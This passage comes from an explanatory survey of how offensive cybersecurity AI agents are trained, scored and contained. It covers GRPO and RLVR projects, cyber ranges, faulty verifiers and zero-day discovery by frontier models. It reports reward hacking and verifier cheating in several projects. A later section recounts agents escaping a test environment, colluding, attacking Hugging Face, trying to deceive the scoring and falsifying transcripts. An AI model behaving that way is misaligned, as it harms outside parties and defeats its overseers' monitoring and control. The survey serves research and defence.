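A model can also be its own teacher. In Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, researchers mainly at Princeton University ran an open 32-billion-parameter coding model once on 54 InterCode-CTF tasks. They fine-tuned it on its 33 successes, and it improved on 36 tasks that it had not practised. But too much training made its attempts more alike, which shows up in a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate is:

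pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 84%. After ten passes through the 33 trajectories, Wei's model did better on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its pass@k fell behind at larger k because additional attempts tended to repeat the same approach.

### Rewarding the model's own attempts

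Unlike fine-tuning on successes, which usually happens once, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses failed attempts and repeats the cycle of attempts and training with the updated model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, became the usual algorithm for training language models this way with modest computing resources.

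GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average of its group. If the group has G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the score that guides training, called the advantage, is:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Suppose a group has 16 attempts, and the verifier gives 1 for a captured flag and 0 otherwise. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625, so the success has an advantage of +0.9375 and each failure has −0.0625. Training makes the commands in the successful attempt considerably more likely and those in each failed attempt slightly less likely. If 15 attempts succeed, each success gets +0.0625 and the one failure gets −0.9375. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

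If all 16 attempts fail, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. At one success in 100 attempts, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16 (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85).

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 4 with no success | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
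| 1 in 10 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The problem is worst for the tasks most worth learning. He et al. describe the main remaining bottlenecks for agents trained this way as the rarity of successful attacks and the resources needed to reset the target for every attempt. Larger groups of attempts help slowly. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a group needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A remedy that takes fewer resources is to train on easier tasks, and another is to give partial rewards for steps short of the flag. Two projects in 2025 used both.

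### Random-Crypto

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) avoided the shortage of tasks by generating them. Its program, Random-Crypto, chooses one of 50 cryptographic schemes, picks random settings, encrypts a random flag and has a language model add a short story. It can produce almost any number of challenges, and a model cannot have memorised the flags. The team generated 5,000 challenges for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing.

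The trained model was Llama-3.1-8B, which could run Python code up to four times per challenge. Training took about 250 steps on a single graphics processor. Each step used four challenges with eight attempts at each, for roughly 8,000 attempts in total.

Capturing the flag earned a reward of 1.0. Running code without an error earned 0.5, a correctly written request to the tool 0.2, and an answer in the right format 0.1, so a model could collect 0.8 without solving the challenge. In early trials with harder challenges, models learned to collect only these smaller rewards, because they captured the flag too rarely for that reward to shape their behaviour. This was mild reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. Muzsai and colleagues responded by training only on easy challenges, which a person could solve by hand within minutes, and by penalising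 invented tool outputs and flags guessed before any work.

During training, the share of attempts that captured the flag rose steadily from 10% to 30%. The model learned the answer format within the first 50 steps, so later gains came from solving the challenges. After training, its pass@8 score on new challenges was between 0.88 and 0.90, depending on whether training had included hints. The score before training is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 0.35 while its tables imply 0.10, from a test that also included harder challenges. The gain is large either way, but the model remained unreliable. Even the most consistent version solved only 24% of the challenges in at least five of its eight attempts.

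The evidence that these skills transferred to other tests is mixed. On 120 picoCTF challenges, pass@8 rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the two versions trained with hints, but barely changed for the version trained without them. Most of those challenges include files that the agent could not handle well. On a multiple-choice cryptography quiz, one version's pass@8 rose from 0.04 to 0.19. But if each question has one right answer, random guessing should succeed at least once in eight attempts about two thirds of the time, even with eight options. The model therefore probably failed to give a usable answer most of the time, so the improvement may have little to do with cryptography.

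### Pentest-R1

Kong, Hu and colleagues, who had built VulnBot, turned to training later in 2025. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO in two stages. The first stage used more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice machines, which the team split into about 14,000 steps. Each step recorded the expert's command and its output, and another language model wrote a plausible thought to precede the command.

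In this first stage, the model was given everything up to a certain step and proposed the next command. It earned 1.0 for matching the expert's command exactly and less for a close match. The commands were never run, so this stage is closer to imitation than to RLVR, and an equally effective command that differed from the expert's could earn nothing for accuracy.

The second stage was RLVR on live InterCode-CTF challenges, with four attempts per task and up to eight turns each. Capturing the flag earned 1.0, each valid command that ran successfully earned 0.1, and each failed command subtracted 0.1. These small rewards let the model learn how to use the terminal even from a group of attempts that captured no flags, since the attempts will differ in how many commands worked. But eight commands that ran and achieved nothing would earn 0.8, not far below the reward for capturing the flag immediately.

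Kong and colleagues trained versions with and without each stage and tested them on AutoPenBench and Cybench. The table shows the number of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Training | AutoPenBench, of 33 | Cybench, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| GRPO on walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| GRPO on live CTFs | 3 | 4 |
| Both GRPO stages | 8 | 6 |

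The full method raised scores from 3.0% to 24.2% on AutoPenBench and from 7.5% to 15.0% on Cybench. The trained model also used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench. Kong's team concludes that the two stages reinforce each other. The AutoPenBench results suggest this too, but the Cybench gain is only three tasks, and another set of attempts could produce a different result.

Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs achieved nothing, although the same method had worked well for Cyber-Zero, CTF-Dojo and xOffense. One possible reason is that a walkthrough records only an expert's successful route, so the model never sees how to recover from a mistake, whereas Zhuo's simulated contestants made mistakes and corrected them. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to copy thoughts that another model invented for the expert, while GRPO rewards the command and lets the model work out its own reasoning.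 xOffense learned from similar material, but its model was four times as large.

### What else the same money could buy

Training is only one way to improve an agent. Wei and colleagues asked how much someone with no outside help could improve an agent with eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. Their unmodified agent solved 58% of the InterCode-CTF test tasks in a single attempt. They tried giving the agent more attempts, letting each attempt run longer, fine-tuning the model on its own successes, and having the model revise either its instructions or its workflow.

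The best result came from having the model revise its instructions after each failure, without changing its weights. This raised the score by more than 40%, to above 80%. The increase somewhat overstates the method's benefit because it compares several attempts with one. Training used more of the budget because it required practice tasks, a round of attempts and further tests to check that the new version was better.

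Repeated attempts also need a target that the agent can reset or copy, such as a program on its own computer. A login page that locks after several failures may allow only one serious attempt, so the preparation has to happen beforehand. Training should therefore matter more against live systems than the $36 comparison suggests. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety evaluators who test a model only as its developer released it will underestimate what others can do with it.

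### Small models against larger ones

The clearest achievement of 2025 is that training let small open models match or overtake some much larger ones on CTFs and practice machines.

| Trained model | Test | Score | Larger models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero, 32 billion | Three CTF sets, one attempt | 33.4% | DeepSeek-V3 30.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 39.0% |
| CTF-Dojo, 32 billion | Three CTF sets, one attempt | 31.9% | DeepSeek-V3 30.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 39.0% |
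| xOffense, 32 billion | AutoPenBench | 72.7% | Llama 3.1 405B in VulnBot 30.3% |
| Pentest-R1, 8 billion | AutoPenBench, best of three | 24.2% | GPT-4o 21.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.3% |
| Random-Crypto, 8 billion | Cryptography, best of eight | 88–90% | GPT-4.1 34%, o3 92% |

Several of these comparisons favour the trained model. Muzsai and colleagues wrote their prompts to suit Llama-3.1-8B, and their scores for GPT-4.1 and o3 include harder challenges. Kong and colleagues gave Pentest-R1 three attempts on Cybench, but the scores they list for GPT-4o and o1-preview are identical to the benchmark's own 2024 results, in which each model had one attempt. The larger models were also general ones, with no preparation for these tests. The fairest comparisons are between a trained model and its untrained version, and the gains from training are substantial in all five projects.

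On AutoPenBench, xOffense, which was trained by imitation, scored three times as high as Pentest-R1, which was trained with RLVR. This is weak evidence about the training methods, because xOffense also had four times as many parameters and an elaborate scaffold. The result does show that expert workflows were still useful after training. No one in this group had applied RLVR to a large model; that came in 2026.

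None of the five projects showed an agent discovering a zero-day. Every test used a challenge with a known answer or a flaw that was already public. CTF-Dojo uncovered four errors in its source archive, but these were faults in the challenges themselves, such as wrongly recorded flags. In their survey, He and colleagues credit RLVR with letting agents find "previously undocumented attack strategies". A strategy missing from human demonstrations may be new, but finding one is not the same as finding an unknown flaw in software that people use. Pentest-R1, one of the two systems the survey cites for this phase, was tested only on CTFs and known flaws.

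VulnLLM-R, Big Sleep and the *CyberGym* agents found zero-days, but their teams had not trained a model on attempts to attack running programs, so these finds do not fill this gap.

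## Early 2026, why trained agents were called underexplored

In February 2026, Zhuo, Ding, Guo and Meng called trained agents underexplored in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Published training projects had mostly used fairly small open models and tasks with known answers. They still expected training to displace expert workflows, as it already had for software engineering agents. Cyber ranges record how attacks unfold, from reconnaissance to the final compromise, and researchers could turn those records into training trajectories. Success also seemed easy to check, because an exploit "either succeeds in triggering a vulnerability or fails". Agents rewarded only for the outcome might even find strategies that nobody had written down.

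### How far the software comparison holds

That description of success doesn't distinguish between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. A sanitizer can confirm that a PoC triggers a flaw, but not whether an attacker could gain anything from it, and for many flaws nobody knows.

Software repair mostly avoids this problem. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs that programmers have already fixed, with tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, so every task has at least one known solution. A penetration test is harder to score than either. The client wants to learn about as many weaknesses as possible without the tester causing damage or touching systems outside the agreement, and capturing a flag doesn't measure any of that. According to He and colleagues, the most common specialised agents are those for gaining privileges on a single machine, where the agent can see everything relevant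 and success is precisely defined. Company networks and web applications are more open-ended, and fewer teams have built agents for them.

Passing a test suite is also weaker evidence of success than the comparison assumes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models look for patches that pass the tests of a SWE-bench Verified task but behave differently from the programmers' fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. The sample is small, and some of the differences may be harmless. Software agents improved a great deal despite tests like these, so a verifier evidently doesn't have to be perfect for training to work. But the stronger model got past the same tests more than twice as often, so a verifier that is good enough for this year's model may not be good enough for next year's.

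The comparison with software therefore works best for writing PoCs, where a sanitizer serves roughly the same purpose as a test suite, and least well for intrusions into whole networks.

### Data, labels and tools

Zhuo et al. list several obstacles, starting with the shortage of attack data. Public databases describe flaws but rarely how a real intrusion proceeded, and publishing such records raises ethical problems. Training a model on its own attempts partly avoids this shortage, because the model needs targets to attack more than examples of other people's attacks. But someone has to build those targets. By September 2026, *Feyospace-v1* (2026) had assembled 69,854 security environments that build correctly, and still had far more candidate flaws than it could reliably reproduce.

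Noisy labels are the next obstacle. Labelling flaws and malware takes expertise and time, and datasets such as BigVul contained many errors. Running the program removes much of this problem because a crash can be observed directly. But if a flaw is wrongly labelled as exploitable, the agent has no honest way to complete the task, and training could reward only cheating.

Agents also make little use of specialist tools. According to Zhuo and his co-authors, they fall back on ordinary shell and search commands even where a fuzzer or CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that suggest flaws, would work better. There is little evidence of progress on this. The environments in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) include the compiled program, which *CyberGym* withholds, so that an agent can run it under a debugger and learn from the results. A model can therefore learn to use such tools there, but this doesn't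 show how well it learns them.

Unusual targets are a harder problem to solve. Security work includes many rare cases, and attackers change their methods, so a model may encounter situations its training never covered. Larger models reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Large company networks add another difficulty. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) points out that a small fact from the beginning of an intrusion may matter only much later, and that a model cannot rely on its weights to keep track of it. Even a well-trained agent would probably need a scaffold that stores what it has found, much as xOffense ran a fine-tuned model inside VulnBot's workflow.

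### Building ranges by machine

Most training environments contain only one flawed program. Experts used to design networks of several machines by hand, because each flaw has to give the attacker the access needed to exploit the next. If the first flaw lets an attacker read files but the second requires running commands from inside the network, the attacker can't exploit the second.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this design work. Its agents first attacked 257 flawed programs one at a time and noted what access each attack needed and gave. This worked for 239 of them. Software then combined the flaws into three-step chains inside templates of company networks, and discarded 92% of the 23,789 combinations because the access did not match or the network would block the attack. An agent with notes from the earlier attacks then tried each remaining chain from start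 to finish. The team kept the 1,148 of 1,840 candidate ranges (62.4%) in which the agent reached the end. Setting up a range and making the first check took about 16 minutes on average.

Running the full attack was a necessary check because, in a sample of 200 candidates, 190 networks started up correctly but the agent completed the attack in only 120. Combining flaws at random would have worked poorly, since only 4% of the resulting ranges passed.

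Keeping only ranges that an agent has beaten also guarantees that every task has a solution, which deals with wrong labels. But the method discards some good ranges, probably including hard ones. When Jiang's team gave 150 rejected ranges to a stronger model, the model completed 12. The ranges are also less varied than their total suggests, because the 1,148 ranges contain only 287 different chains, each placed in four networks of different sizes. All the vulnerabilities are publicly known, and the networks have no defenders.

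Four general models then attempted the ranges without the notes. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best and completed 55.7% when told which flaw was on which machine. It completed 15.4% when given only an entry address and an objective. Depending on the model, between 25% and 47% of the runs that broke into the first machine failed later in the chain.

The project also produced 5,541 trajectories, about half of them successful, and marked each objective the agent reached. These marks could help with training when full successes are rare. Among the attempts that started with only an address and an objective, 15% completed the chain but 46% reached at least one of its three objectives. Rewarding each objective would therefore give a model about three times as many rewarded attempts to learn from. Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the trajectories, so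 their value for training is unknown. They are releasing the trajectories for research only, under controls, which eases the shortage of attack data for only some teams.

### Ranges with live defenders

In an ordinary cyber range, nothing changes unless the attacker changes it. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) that such ranges are becoming too easy, and propose adding AI defenders that watch for intruders and respond. They tested the idea in one-hour sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender, on two networks from MHBench, the collection that Singer and colleagues built to test Incalmo.

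| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look. On the larger network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, apparently for ordinary users as well as the attacker. No company could accept such an outage. The score measured only how many flags the defenders kept from the attacker, so a defender trained on it would learn to disconnect the network.

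Results were more mixed in two commercial ranges from a company whose staff co-wrote the paper. The defender had a 30-minute head start and knew the layout and passwords of the whole network. In one range, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. In the other, it took over 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed.

Live defenders are appealing for training attackers because the task becomes harder as models improve, without anyone redesigning it, but they would also make successes rarer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used the ranges only for testing, so it is still unknown whether an agent could learn much from them.

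### The cost of an attempt

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and long intrusions often fail. One remedy is to reward more than the final result. He et al. describe a model for gaining privileges on Linux whose reward also reflects how quickly it works and how well it explores the machine, with penalties for invalid or repeated commands. Attacks across several machines are harder to train for because they combine long records, rare successes and resource-intensive resets. He et al. consider such training impractical with current RLVR methods, and leave open whether more attempts would be enough or whether training needs a new design.

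Training an agent on cyber ranges would be slow. Kimi-K3's median attempt at one of Jiang's ranges took 44.6 minutes. Muzsai's team used roughly 8,000 attempts to train a small model on cryptography. At 44.6 minutes each, that many attempts run one after another would take about 250 days, not counting the time to restore each network. Teams can save time by running many copies of a range at once, but they have to pay for every copy.

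Unreliable infrastructure adds to the waste. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times as a single agent on a commercial practice network with 27 flags. Eight of the runs ended with at most one flag because connections dropped or tools froze. A verifier that checks only the flags would count all eight low scores against the agent.

Simulation takes much less compute. A reduced version of *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulated network with attackers and defenders, runs about 250,000 steps a second on an ordinary processor. *NASimJax* (2026) trains agents similarly fast to find a route through a segmented company network. But like CybORG, both represent an exploit as a single move.

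A language model can simulate the details instead. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a terminal would display after each command and can replace the real terminal during reinforcement learning. This extends the idea behind Cyber-Zero's simulated terminal. In security, the simulator might wrongly predict that an exploit works, and training would then reward the exploit. The simulator could plausibly teach an agent to use a terminal and recover from mistakes, but memory errors depend on exact details of a program, so at some point the agent has to attack the real program.

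### Faulty verifiers

Even with the real program to run, a verifier has to check more than whether the program crashes. Large C and C++ projects may have dozens of reachable crashes besides the one in the task, so the verifier in *MiMo-V2.6* requires the right type of error in the right place. According to He and colleagues, designing the verifier is one of the main bottlenecks in extending RLVR to new kinds of attack.

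Verifiers for more general tasks have proved easy to fool. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three advanced models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code. The models cheated successfully on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. Because the models were asked to cheat, these figures show how many tasks they could cheat on, not how often agents cheat unprompted. In one task, an agent could pass with a fake package, a fake process or a fake program, so closing one loophole would have left the others open. The paper proposes repairing the verifier, attacking it again, and repeating the process.

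*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, the software that scores the agent, before training. Fuzzing can reveal, for example, that the verifier accepts a printed claim of success as proof. Such checks seem especially important in security, because an agent trained to find software flaws also learns to find them in the verifier.

### Whether to build offensive agents at all

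Some of the neglect was deliberate. Zhuo and his co-authors complain that most AI developers avoid offensive work altogether, and argue that avoiding it will not stop attackers from getting such agents. They imagine a skilled criminal who wants money and is limited mainly by labour. An agent removes much of that limit. If thousands of attempts cost little, a low success rate can still be profitable, and it becomes worthwhile to attack small or obscure systems that did not justify a person's time. Refusal training, filters and access controls slow misuse, but attackers who run open models on their own machines can remove or avoid them. The paper therefore argues that defenders need their own offensive agents to learn which flaws attackers are likely to use.

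Zhuo and his co-authors answer the objection that criminals will avoid tools that often fail. They point out that early phishing kits and exploit toolkits were unreliable too, but spread because they were cheap. Two cases reported in July 2026, which Happe and colleagues cite in their paper on the ethics of these agents, supported this argument. One was JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. The other was a break-in at Thailand's finance ministry by an agent in an open-source scaffold.

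Neither case is evidence that attackers train their own models, and much of the dispute depends on this point. If most attackers use whatever models they can get, a research team that trains a better offensive agent and loses control of it gives them a capability they would otherwise lack. If attackers can soon train equally good agents themselves, researchers who hold back mainly hurt defenders.

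Happe and his co-authors worry more about the spread of agents. Agents are unpredictable in what they do, what damage they can cause and who can use them. Older tools were usually unpredictable in only one of these ways. A fuzzer's discoveries are unpredictable, but it takes skill to run and only produces a list of crashes. Metasploit let many more people use exploits, but each exploit was a fixed program that the user aimed at a target. Agents combine all three kinds of unpredictability, so limits on one no longer make up for the others.

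This also disrupts the usual way of publishing security research. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the software's makers and wait for a fix before releasing it, but the developers of an agent that attacks whatever it encounters have no specific software maker to warn. They may also lose control of what the agent can do. Happe and his co-authors imagine a careful developer whose safeguards work until a user replaces the model with a stronger one that gets around them. They hesitate to blame the developer for harm nobody could have foreseen, which leaves responsibility divided among the user, the scaffold's maker and the model's maker.

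They expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, partly because finding flaws now takes less work than dealing with the reports. The share of valid security reports sent to cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, as people submitted reports that AI had made up. In early 2026 cURL's maintainers stopped paying for reports. The quality then improved so much that they were spending hours a day on good reports. Zhuo argues that offensive agents will shorten the time between discovery and repair, but this depends on someone having the time to handle the reports.

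Happe and his co-authors don't ask researchers to stop. They generally prefer open models, but advise anyone who builds a model with offensive skills to keep its weights private, check customers' identities and monitor use. They also say a person should oversee the agent when it runs outside a contained test network. They concede that this oversight prevents accidents but not crimes, because a criminal overseeing the agent can approve the attack.

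### Tiered release and defence-only agents

Zhuo and his co-authors propose three safeguards similar to this advice. One is tiered release, in which developers would test each version of an offensive agent on standard benchmarks and use the results to decide where it may run and who may use it. Anthropic applied a similar idea when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. However, the same paper says that current benchmarks leave out important parts of an attack, such as chaining exploits and controlling machines after a break-in, so an agent could end up in too low a tier.

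Another safeguard is to keep the offensive agent private and release only what developers learn from it. They would turn its findings into repairs, tests and training material for separate agents that detect, explain and fix flaws.

The experiments with live defenders give some support to this separation. A small model called alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench, but as a defender on the two networks it protected as many flags as Claude Opus 4.6 did, give or take one. On the commercial range that modelled a company, however, it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out of machines, and the attacker took 11 of 13 flags, as many as with no defence. Weak attackers can evidently do routine defensive work, but harder cases may need a model that would also be dangerous as an attacker.

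An agent that only locates and explains flaws could still do much of an attacker's work. In Fang's one-day test, GPT-4 exploited far more flaws when it had a short description of each.

The remaining safeguard is to confine offensive agents to audited ranges that are strictly isolated from the internet, give them as little access to tools as possible, and keep logs that reveal any tampering. An accident a few months later tested how hard it is to confine agents this way.

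### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on *ExploitGym* to measure the most they could do offensively, and had reduced their tendency to refuse for this purpose. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained passwords and some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI traced the activity only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

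Three researchers from the independent evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers are approximate because the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

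Impossible tasks played a large part. Nobody had shown that every flaw in *ExploitGym* could be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours. They kept going because they had read that the benchmark also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI's first statement described an attempt to steal the solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Either way, believing that there was a stricter check gave the agents a reason to attack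 another company and did not make them give up.

Training had also contributed. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI found that during a reinforcement-learning run, the model increasingly tried to find hidden files and probe the scoring system, and that training reinforced these attempts. The one example it describes came from a task about recreating a software package, not a security task. Faulty verifiers in ordinary tasks may therefore have reinforced habits that became dangerous once the model had a security task and fewer restraints.

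OpenAI's environment fell short of what Zhuo and his co-authors had proposed. The company already monitored models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, some staff had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team rebuilt the service that agents had been misusing, but the people in charge did not realise what the agents had used it for, and the evaluations resumed.

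The incident shows that the proposal is hard to carry out, though it doesn't refute it. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out through the one service it had left open. That service existed because agents need to install software, and an agent that learns to use more security tools will usually need more of this kind of access. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An audited range would therefore have to keep its records where a skilled attacker inside it cannot reach them.

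Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and scaffold it uses for ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during *ExploitGym*. But anyone measuring or training offensive skill has a reason to remove such restraints, so a range cannot depend on them. Happe et al. report that an agent from Anthropic also escaped its test environment and compromised outside services.

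OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also expanding training that rewards an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping.

Hugging Face's security staff used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first chose Anthropic's Claude Opus, but its security safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to an open model. Happe and his co-authors report this as a drawback of the closed access they recommend. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme that gives approved defenders access to its models.

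## From February 2026, general-purpose models that find zero-days

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model that they considered capable enough at hacking to need new restrictions, but they explained the skill differently. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February, directly to find software flaws. Anthropic announced the general-purpose Claude Mythos Preview in April and said its hacking skills were a by-product of general progress. If Anthropic is right, a model can learn to find zero-days without the cybersecurity training that the three-stage table associates with that ability.

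### Anthropic's search for unknown flaws

In the weeks before the announcement, a small team at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for zero-days, mostly memory errors in open-source software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler scaffold than VulnBot's or Incalmo's. Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, runs in a container that holds the program and its source code and has no internet connection. A one-paragraph prompt asks the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code to identify a possible flaw, then runs the program to test it, and can use a debugger. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a PoC.

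For a large project, the team runs many copies of the agent at once and assigns each a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and the search starts with the highest-rated files. Another copy then reads the finished reports and filters out flaws that are real but unimportant. People designed this division of labour, but the model decides how to look for a flaw, so the scaffold contains very little expert procedure.

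The team chose zero-days partly because Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum score on most of the older benchmarks. The team also wanted to rule out memory, since the model cannot have read about a flaw that nobody had reported. When asked to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

The finds include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system; and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. Anthropic also reports zero-days in every major browser and operating system. The flaws vary in seriousness. Mythos Preview wrote a complete exploit for the FreeBSD flaw with no human help after the initial request, while Carlini's team thinks the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. An outside company had already used the older Claude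 Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the more useful figure.

After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. It did better at gaining full privileges from an ordinary account on the same machine. In nearly a dozen cases it did this by combining two, three or four flaws.

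### From crashes to control

Anthropic's older models could find flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla has since repaired, into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini's team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register, which is a step towards an exploit. The team does not give the total number of attempts for Mythos Preview, so its success rate is unknown. The test ran the engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would have needed further flaws to take over a real user's machine.

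Another test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. The team graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2 together, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

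Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-level crashes as the older models. It also took full control of ten programs, all with the latest patches installed, while the older models took control of none. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate for an attacker who wants to break a particular program, but it is more worrying if the attacker doesn't mind which program breaks.

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported Mythos Preview's results on three exploitation benchmarks.

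| Benchmark | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 past flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's browser | Full code execution on 21 | 2, by a model in a proprietary scaffold |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws in programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 157 exploits | 120 |
| SCONE-bench | 12 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) | All 12, worth $35 million in simulation | About $20 million |

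ExploitBench is the most informative of the three because it leaves V8's own sandbox on, whereas the main *ExploitGym* results come from tests with defences off. It also divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. Most models could trigger the flaws, and Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards made some progress inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview escaped it reliably. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's makers verified the results.

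The model received the patch for each V8 flaw, so these were one-days, and it could have memorized published exploits. One case suggests that it did more than reproduce them. Public exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created the benchmark, had privately discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

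On *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but in 69 cases it exploited a different flaw from the intended one. The benchmark counts these cases as failures, although the exploits would still be useful to an attacker. On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview led by $15 million largely because it was the only model to exploit every contract. The benchmark has only 12 contracts, so one large contract can decide the ranking.

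### Checking thousands of reports

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview has found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. It hired professional security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if the remaining reports are equally accurate, they include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

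That extrapolation is shaky because Anthropic sends its contractors the most severe findings, so the 198 reports are probably not a random sample. It is also unclear whether the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own. The agreement is still useful to know about, since maintainers with more reports than they can read need to know which to read first.

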